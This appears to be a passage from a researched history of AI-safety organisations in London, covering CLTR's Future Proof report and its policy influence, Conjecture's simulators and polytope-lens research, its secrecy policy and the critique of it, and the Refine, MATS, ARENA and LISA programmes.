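Outside opinion of CLR at the end of 2022 was friendly but not always enthusiastic. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, was glad that someone was working on fates worse than extinction. He credited CLR with occasional "small amounts" of progress but thought it put too much effort into obvious dead ends. CLR published his comments among its testimonials while fundraising. A sudden funding shortfall had forced it to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and its staff had taken voluntary pay cuts.

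Interest in conflict between AI systems has since spread well beyond the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has dozens of co-authors, including Clifton. CLR itself has turned to "safe Pareto improvements", ways of bargaining that should leave no side worse off, and wants AI companies to avoid ruling them out by mistake.

### Alpenglow becomes CLTR

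The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) tried to influence ministers and civil servants and was much less involved in technical research. Sources give different years for its founding. TIME dates it to 2020 and Failure First's directory entry, *Center for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR)*, to 2021, while CLTR's undated *About* page places it "five years ago". The company behind it was incorporated earlier, on 11 November 2019, according to Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, and Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED* lists Angus Mercer as a director from the same day.

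November 2019 is therefore the best date for the organisation's legal founding. The later dates may reflect when it became active or better known. Three more directors joined in February and March 2020. By the end of May 2021 the organisation was using the name CLTR in public instead of Alpenglow, though the company was still called Alpenglow.

Mercer founded CLTR with Sophie Dannreuther. Mercer was a lawyer who had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and a policy adviser and speechwriter in its Secretary of State's office. Dannreuther had worked in seven government departments, most recently as a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, and had co-founded HIPE, the careers network for civil servants. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes CLTR's purpose as connecting policymakers with academics who work on long-term problems.

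CLTR's two founders were its only staff until the end of 2021. Its largest known donor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave more than $2.8 million over three funding rounds up to June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave another $100,000. CLTR's annual report for 2022 also mentioned more than £1 million from a private foundation.

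### Future Proof

CLTR published its best-known report, *Future Proof*, on 2 June 2021, when the pandemic had made ministers unusually interested in disaster risks. Its lead authors were Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, and CLTR's two founders (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). Most of the other eight contributors came from Oxford and Cambridge. Sam Hilton, who ran the parliamentary group for future generations, wrote the chapter on risk management.

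Three people wrote the chapter on AI: Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jade Leung, who worked for OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board. They warned about misuse, accidents and gradual changes such as the concentration of power in a few companies. They also discussed human-level AI, citing a survey in which the median scientist expected it by 2040, and called it an extreme risk if it did not share human objectives. But most of their recommendations dealt with AI as it was then:

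- The government should build up its own capacity to track progress in AI, for £600,000 a year.
- It should bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, for £1.5 million a year.
- It should keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and try to persuade other countries to do the same.
- It should test the safety and security of its computer and AI systems throughout their lives, for £200,000 a year.
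- The Ministry of Defence should change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which required an almost human-level understanding that no weapon then in development would have.

A separate chapter on research recommended more money for AI safety and a pool of free computing power for safety research and socially beneficial projects. This would have cost £35 million a year, about fifteen times as much as the three priced recommendations in the AI chapter combined. The proposal was meant to help researchers outside the big companies, who often could not afford to experiment on large AI systems.

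In December 2021 CLTR announced that it had hired Whittlestone as head of AI policy and Gabriella Overödder, a former director of Effective Altruism Sweden, to manage its growth to a team of six. Whittlestone started in March 2022 and, according to CLTR, had by November responded to the government's plans for regulating AI and co-authored evidence for a parliamentary inquiry. DeepMind's governance staff worked on some of the same questions, but CLTR's staff could criticise AI companies without criticising their own employer. Whittlestone later told TIME that people in industry were vulnerable to conflicts of interest. CLTR had some of the same problem, because Leung remained on its board until December 2022.

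### Did the government listen?

In September 2021, less than four months after *Future Proof*, ministers presented the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) to Parliament. It stated that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, a line that AI safety researchers soon quoted, including in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*. Some of the strategy's promises also resembled CLTR's requests.

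| What *Future Proof* requested | What the National AI Strategy promised |
|---|---|
| Money to track progress in AI | More precise and timely monitoring of progress in AI |
| A scheme to bring technical experts into government | An evaluation of the government's technical expertise |
| A pool of free computing power for safety and other research | An evaluation of how valuable research infrastructure is |

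The match is close enough that officials may well have read the report. But CLTR wanted the government to spend money on expertise and computing, and the government promised only to look into those problems. Ministers were also interested before the report came out. The government's Integrated Review of security and foreign policy had called for preparation against unlikely catastrophes in March 2021, and an AI strategy was on the way. CLTR may have influenced officials privately before June, but there is no public evidence that it did.

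Even if the strategy did draw on ideas in *Future Proof*, they could have reached the government through Ord or Whittlestone rather than through CLTR. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. Whittlestone, who was still at Cambridge, had given expert advice to the Office for AI, the unit that the strategy put in charge of assessing long-term risks. Ord welcomed the strategy's attention to longer-term challenges, as did Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but their approval is not evidence of who had persuaded the government.

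The case that CLTR influenced defence policy is weaker. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) aimed to make the armed forces "AI ready", adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage, recruit skilled people and address policy challenges. Any defence ministry might have chosen these aims without advice from a think tank, and rapid adoption was not CLTR's main concern. An automated source check in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* refers to CLTR input on the strategy, but does not identify the source or describe what changed as a result. CLTR may well have been one of several groups that officials consulted.

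The evidence that CLTR had access to influential people is better. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, endorsed *Future Proof*. Hilton also gave CLTR some of the credit in a review of the parliamentary group. This access was a considerable achievement for a think tank with two employees, though nobody can show that it changed any wording about AI.

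Around 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was still advising the government on AI and biological risks, including pandemics engineered with AI and the gradual handover of important decisions to machines.

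## Conjecture and the independent researchers

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in London in late 2021, when DeepMind was the city's only large employer of alignment researchers. Leahy and Black had co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that began in 2020 and built large language models for anyone to use. They hoped that safety researchers outside the big companies would study these models. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was, as far as the group knew, the largest publicly available model of its kind. Most of Conjecture's early staff came from EleutherAI. Alfour had run Marigold, a company of more than 30 people that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

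Conjecture's founders later gave March 2022 as its start date, with three founders and five employees, but a team of four was already at work in late 2021. The company announced itself publicly on 8 April 2022 and said that month that it had been in the making for almost a year. Its investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022 and had at least 22 staff by mid-2023.

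### Why a company

The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience relied on donations, but Conjecture's founders wanted to grow faster than they thought donors would allow. Answering questions on the Alignment Forum the weekend after the announcement, Conjecture said it had wanted an investment of about eight figures to get started. That is at least five times the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2021 budget. The founders said effective altruist funders were good at small and medium grants but set more conditions than venture capitalists and hesitated over unproven teams. Within five years, the founders wanted to be able to use a billion dollars to fund many teams of three to ten people, each trying a different approach to alignment.

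Conjecture planned to earn money by selling software services that ran on its own language models. A largely separate team would build the services so that researchers could keep working on alignment. The company would not try to build more capable models than its rivals. One questioner pointed out that Conjecture's website described it as an "artificial general intelligence company" and asked how it would avoid speeding up the race to AGI. Conjecture called the wording overzealous and promised to change it. It admitted that it had no reliable way to prove to other companies that it wasn't competing with them.

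The founders kept a large majority of the voting shares, and Leahy held the only seat on the board. When asked what would keep Conjecture working for humanity if it built a safe AGI first, Leahy replied that no mechanism could guarantee this and that most attempts at one were "security theater". He pledged to remain in control. Founder control gave some protection against investors who might want to put profit first, but none against bad decisions by the founders.

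Conjecture's fundraising did not go as planned. In *Conjecture*, a November 2022 review of the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues wrote that they had given priority to the established alignment funders after all, and had spent a few months making their research easier for those funders to assess. They now thought they should have built products earlier and approached more venture capitalists. The company was setting up a separate brand for its products, Lemma Labs, and in early 2023 it released a transcription tool called Verbalize.

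### Simulators

Part of Conjecture's research was about what kind of thing a language model is. Much of the earlier work on alignment treated an AI as an agent with a goal. Two people who published together under the pseudonym janus argued that a language model, which learns to predict how a text continues, is better thought of as a simulator. The same model can produce what a doctor might plausibly say to a patient or what a villain might say in a speech, depending on the opening it is given. Janus called these characters simulacra. On this view a character can have goals even if the model has none, so researchers should study which characters a text leads the model to produce and how they behave.

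The essay on simulators was popular, especially with people new to the field. Leahy and colleagues wrote that more experienced researchers, who had already formed their own intuitions about language models, did not find it helpful. Leahy and colleagues also regretted spending months on a single main publication. The essay ended with bolder speculation, such as that a sufficiently large model playing a superintelligent character would be superintelligent, without a rigorous argument or experiment to support it. Both people behind janus left Conjecture in late 2022.

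### The polytope lens

Conjecture's other main strand of research was interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes inside. A network is made of many simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on the total if it is above a threshold, or zero if it isn't. Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

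Researchers often deal with this by looking for directions, which are particular combinations of many neurons. One combination might represent dog noses, and the stronger its activity, the more strongly the network represents them. Thresholds complicate this approach because increasing the activity in one layer can switch later neurons on or off. Without thresholds, doubling all the activity in a layer would double the final scores and leave the top answer unchanged. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activity that a picture of a cougar produced, the network classified the animal as a cheetah.

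They instead studied the regions that the thresholds create. For example, a layer with two inputs, *x* and *y*, might have one neuron that computes *x* − 1 and a second that computes *y* − 2, each outputting zero if its result is negative. The lines *x* = 1 and *y* = 2 then divide the plane into four regions. At the point (3, 5) both neurons are on, and the layer outputs (2, 3). At (3, 1) only the first is on, and the output is (2, 0). Within each region the layer follows one simple formula. These flat-sided regions are called polytopes, and each has a code that records which neurons are on. The code is 11 for the region containing (3, 5) and 10 for the region containing (3, 1). The network does almost the same thing in regions whose codes differ by one digit.

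Black and colleagues suggested that a meaning such as "dog nose" might correspond to a group of neighbouring polytopes, and tested three predictions.

They first predicted that small regions would have a single meaning even where neurons did not. They grouped similar patterns of activity in the image classifier and in the language model GPT-2, and most groups had one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. Grouping by the codes alone, without the exact levels of activity, also produced meaningful groups. But a standard method for finding directions also found mostly ones with a single meaning, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer polytopes to directions.

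The second prediction was that a network would place more boundaries between different kinds of things. To test this, the researchers took pairs of images, counted the digits that differed between their codes, and divided by the distance between their patterns of activity. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically very clear, grew in later layers, and did not appear in an untrained network.

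The third test was less successful. Black and colleagues expected the network to change its answer where boundaries were crowded as they scaled a pattern of activity up or down. They found this crowding when they scaled the activity down, but when they scaled it up, the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse.

A commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* objected that any network of this type divides its inputs into polytopes, even one with random settings. The division alone is therefore no evidence that polytopes are a good way to understand what a network has learned. The second experiment partly answers this objection, because only the trained network had boundaries that reflected the classes. But it does not show that people can use polytopes to explain a network, and the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number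 of neurons. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gains outweighed the drawbacks. In the November review, Conjecture's leaders called the practical usefulness of polytopes "negligible" for the time being.

### Secrecy by default

EleutherAI had published much of its work, but Conjecture kept its work secret by default. Leahy said that dangerous information had been hard to handle in an open community, and that people could not take it back once it had spread. In July 2022, Conjecture published its internal policy on infohazards, which are true information that could cause harm if it spread. Conjecture applied the policy to anything that might bring AGI closer, such as a faster way to train networks. Even Conjecture's interest in a published technique for faster training could count as an infohazard, because it might draw attention to the technique.

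The policy sorted projects into three levels. Staff could discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, a private project only with named groups (such as everyone at Conjecture), and a public project with anyone. The policy justified these limits by calculating that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. For five people, the chance is 77%. This calculation assumes that one person's leak does not make another's more likely, but the case for small groups hardly depends on that assumption.

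This meant that staff might know nothing about the projects of colleagues working beside them. Staff could say that they had a secret project but not what it was, and had to avoid writing about it where possible. If someone asked directly, they were to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why. Conjecture asked employees and interns to sign non-disclosure agreements and threatened to dismiss anyone, including senior managers, who leaked on purpose. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and the company would normally agree. A private project could be published only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was considering asking Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known alignment researchers, to be among those outsiders.

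Only Leahy had access to every project. He also decided whether a leak was deliberate, though Alfour would decide if Leahy was the suspect. The founders already controlled the votes, and this secrecy made it harder still for employees to judge the company's strategy. It also limited what outsiders could check. When someone asked on the forum why Conjecture expected its interpretability tools to work on more general systems, the company answered that the explanation might be an infohazard. By November 2022 no other organisation had publicly adopted a similar policy, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately.

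### The critique and the reply

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They judged that its research, even taken together, would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. They also complained that Conjecture's researchers left their assumptions unclear and seemed to choose the evidence that suited them.

Conjecture's leaders had been almost as harsh seven months earlier. In the November review, Leahy and colleagues wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". Unlike the later critics, they thought they had spent too much time polishing their work, and they promised to publish "much more imperfect, sometimes even stupid, stuff more often". The critics had found many of the posts difficult to understand. If they were right, faster publication could make that problem worse, though it would also bring feedback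 sooner. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly supported the plan because so many useful small experiments never appeared in public.

One reader argued that Conjecture was looking for rare, large successes and that it was unfair to judge the company by its first results, since most of its projects would fail. Another replied that funders then needed some other reason to expect a success. The critics thought that $10 million and about twenty people were a lot to devote to speculation. They have a strong case about what Conjecture had shown by the end of 2022. Their case against its researchers is weaker, since Lee Sharkey and colleagues there had also worked on sparse autoencoders, a way to separate the overlapping features in a network that other laboratories later took up.

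The critics also thought that Conjecture had hired too quickly, before finding a promising direction, and that this would make it harder to change course. In November 2022 it switched to "cognitive emulation", which aimed to build AI systems of limited power that reason in humanlike ways. Many of its interpretability researchers then left, including Sharkey.

The critics worried that if one of Conjecture's products succeeded, a competitor with a better language model could copy it, and Conjecture would have to train more powerful models itself or pay another AI company for access. They suggested a rule that would transfer the founders' votes to an outside board if, for example, AGI seemed imminent. Ben Pace, who had hosted Conjecture's staff on a visit to California, had commented on the November review that a product might take three to five years to become profitable, and that the company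 could lose its focus on alignment in that time. Pace also found the team much more competent than expected.

Conjecture called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. It agreed that its research had been weak, but objected that the critics had focused on old plans and used private discussions. The critics answered that more than 90% of the assessment came from public information and their own impressions. Conjecture argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were doing far more to speed up the race, and that anyone who wanted to slow it should push for a ban on superintelligence. This may be true, but it does not explain how Conjecture would resist commercial pressure or who could overrule its founders. In March 2026, Failure First's directory entry *Conjecture* still listed it as an active company working on controllable AI.

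### Refine

From the start, Conjecture also planned to host independent alignment researchers, who live on grants or savings and have no employer. Adam Shimi, a former independent researcher, was to manage them. Independent researchers could choose their own subjects but often struggled to get advice. Shimi explained in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that they got feedback mainly by asking other researchers, and newcomers usually did not know any.

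Shimi's answer was Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture's office in the second half of 2022. It was for people who wanted to develop their own ideas, whereas most training programmes placed newcomers under an established researcher. Participants did not have to work on Conjecture's ideas. Refine covered travel and housing and paid about $3,000 a month after tax. Participants were to spend a month studying the assumptions behind existing approaches, then two months proposing, testing and discarding new ones.

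Refine aimed to produce researchers with radically different research agendas, and by Shimi's own standard none of its five participants succeeded. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi reported that two were pursuing their own ideas, though these were not very different from existing work. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment.

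Shimi thought recruitment was part of the problem. Refine had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, which made it very unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. It had not selected strictly enough for people who could cope with the insecurity of independent work, generate ideas and learn from mistakes. It also needed more exercises and a proper survey of the field at the start. Shimi eventually doubted the aim of training new researchers, since it left the hard question of how to solve alignment to somebody else.

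Refine did better than its score of zero out of five suggests. Three months is a short time to invent a research programme, and Shimi scored the results only a few weeks after Refine ended. Participants wrote about 25 posts, met many other researchers, and all said they would highly recommend Refine. Conjecture had no plans for a second round. Shimi expected other programmes to do the job better and wanted to return to research.

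There is little public evidence of who London's other independent researchers were. Bloom's *Refine*, an index page on the Alignment Forum, lists posts by Paul Bricman and Chin Ze Shen, among others. Bricman wrote about tying an AI's internal representations to human ones, and Shen about treating AI safety as an engineering problem. The posts make some connection with the programme likely, but do not prove that either took part or stayed in London. Independent researchers have no staff pages or annual reports, so the city may have had many more than public records show.

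### MATS, ARENA and a shared office

Conjecture had more success in helping other people's programmes. It became a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and manages money for a project with no legal body of its own. One project it sponsored was MATS, which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran in Berkeley to give new alignment researchers mentors, talks and time for a project. In October 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded Conjecture $457,380 for office space and operations, so that a group that had started in Berkeley could continue in London (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*). The November review already mentions a London cohort, so MATS probably began in London in the last months of 2022. Open Philanthropy gave another $245,000 in April 2023 for the next group (*Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*).

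The other project was ARENA, a course that prepares programmers to work as research engineers in AI safety. Conjecture was sponsoring it by November 2022, but the date of its first round is unclear. The organisers scheduled the second round for 22 May 2023, at a WeWork office in Moorgate, and expected 15 to 25 participants. They would spend six weeks building language models, training agents and learning interpretability. MATS was using the same office, and the organisers hoped participants would learn what research was like by talking to people there.

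The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened in September 2023 and gave these programmes a more permanent home. By 7 November, according to *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023), its office users included the London MATS group of the time and several independent researchers. Three organisations had also moved in: Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour; Leap Labs, an interpretability company; and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. ARENA planned to hold its third round there in January 2024.

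LISA said it chose London because it was the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, and because many capable people could not or did not want to move to California. It also cited the British government's interest in AI safety and visas that were easier to get than in the United States. LISA said that even strong graduates of MATS struggled to find jobs in AI safety, and that those who worked alone were less productive and had nobody to challenge their ideas.

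LISA was seeking support for its own office when it argued that, despite these advantages, "little community infrastructure investment has been made" in London. Open Philanthropy had already given Conjecture just over $700,000 for MATS in London, and the London Effective Altruism Hub had opened a coworking space in 2022. But the grants to Conjecture paid for temporary programmes, and the coworking space served many causes. LISA said that no other office in London was only for AI safety professionals. Open Philanthropy later granted LISA £640,000 over two years for its office, and ARENA scheduled its ninth round there for October and November 2026.
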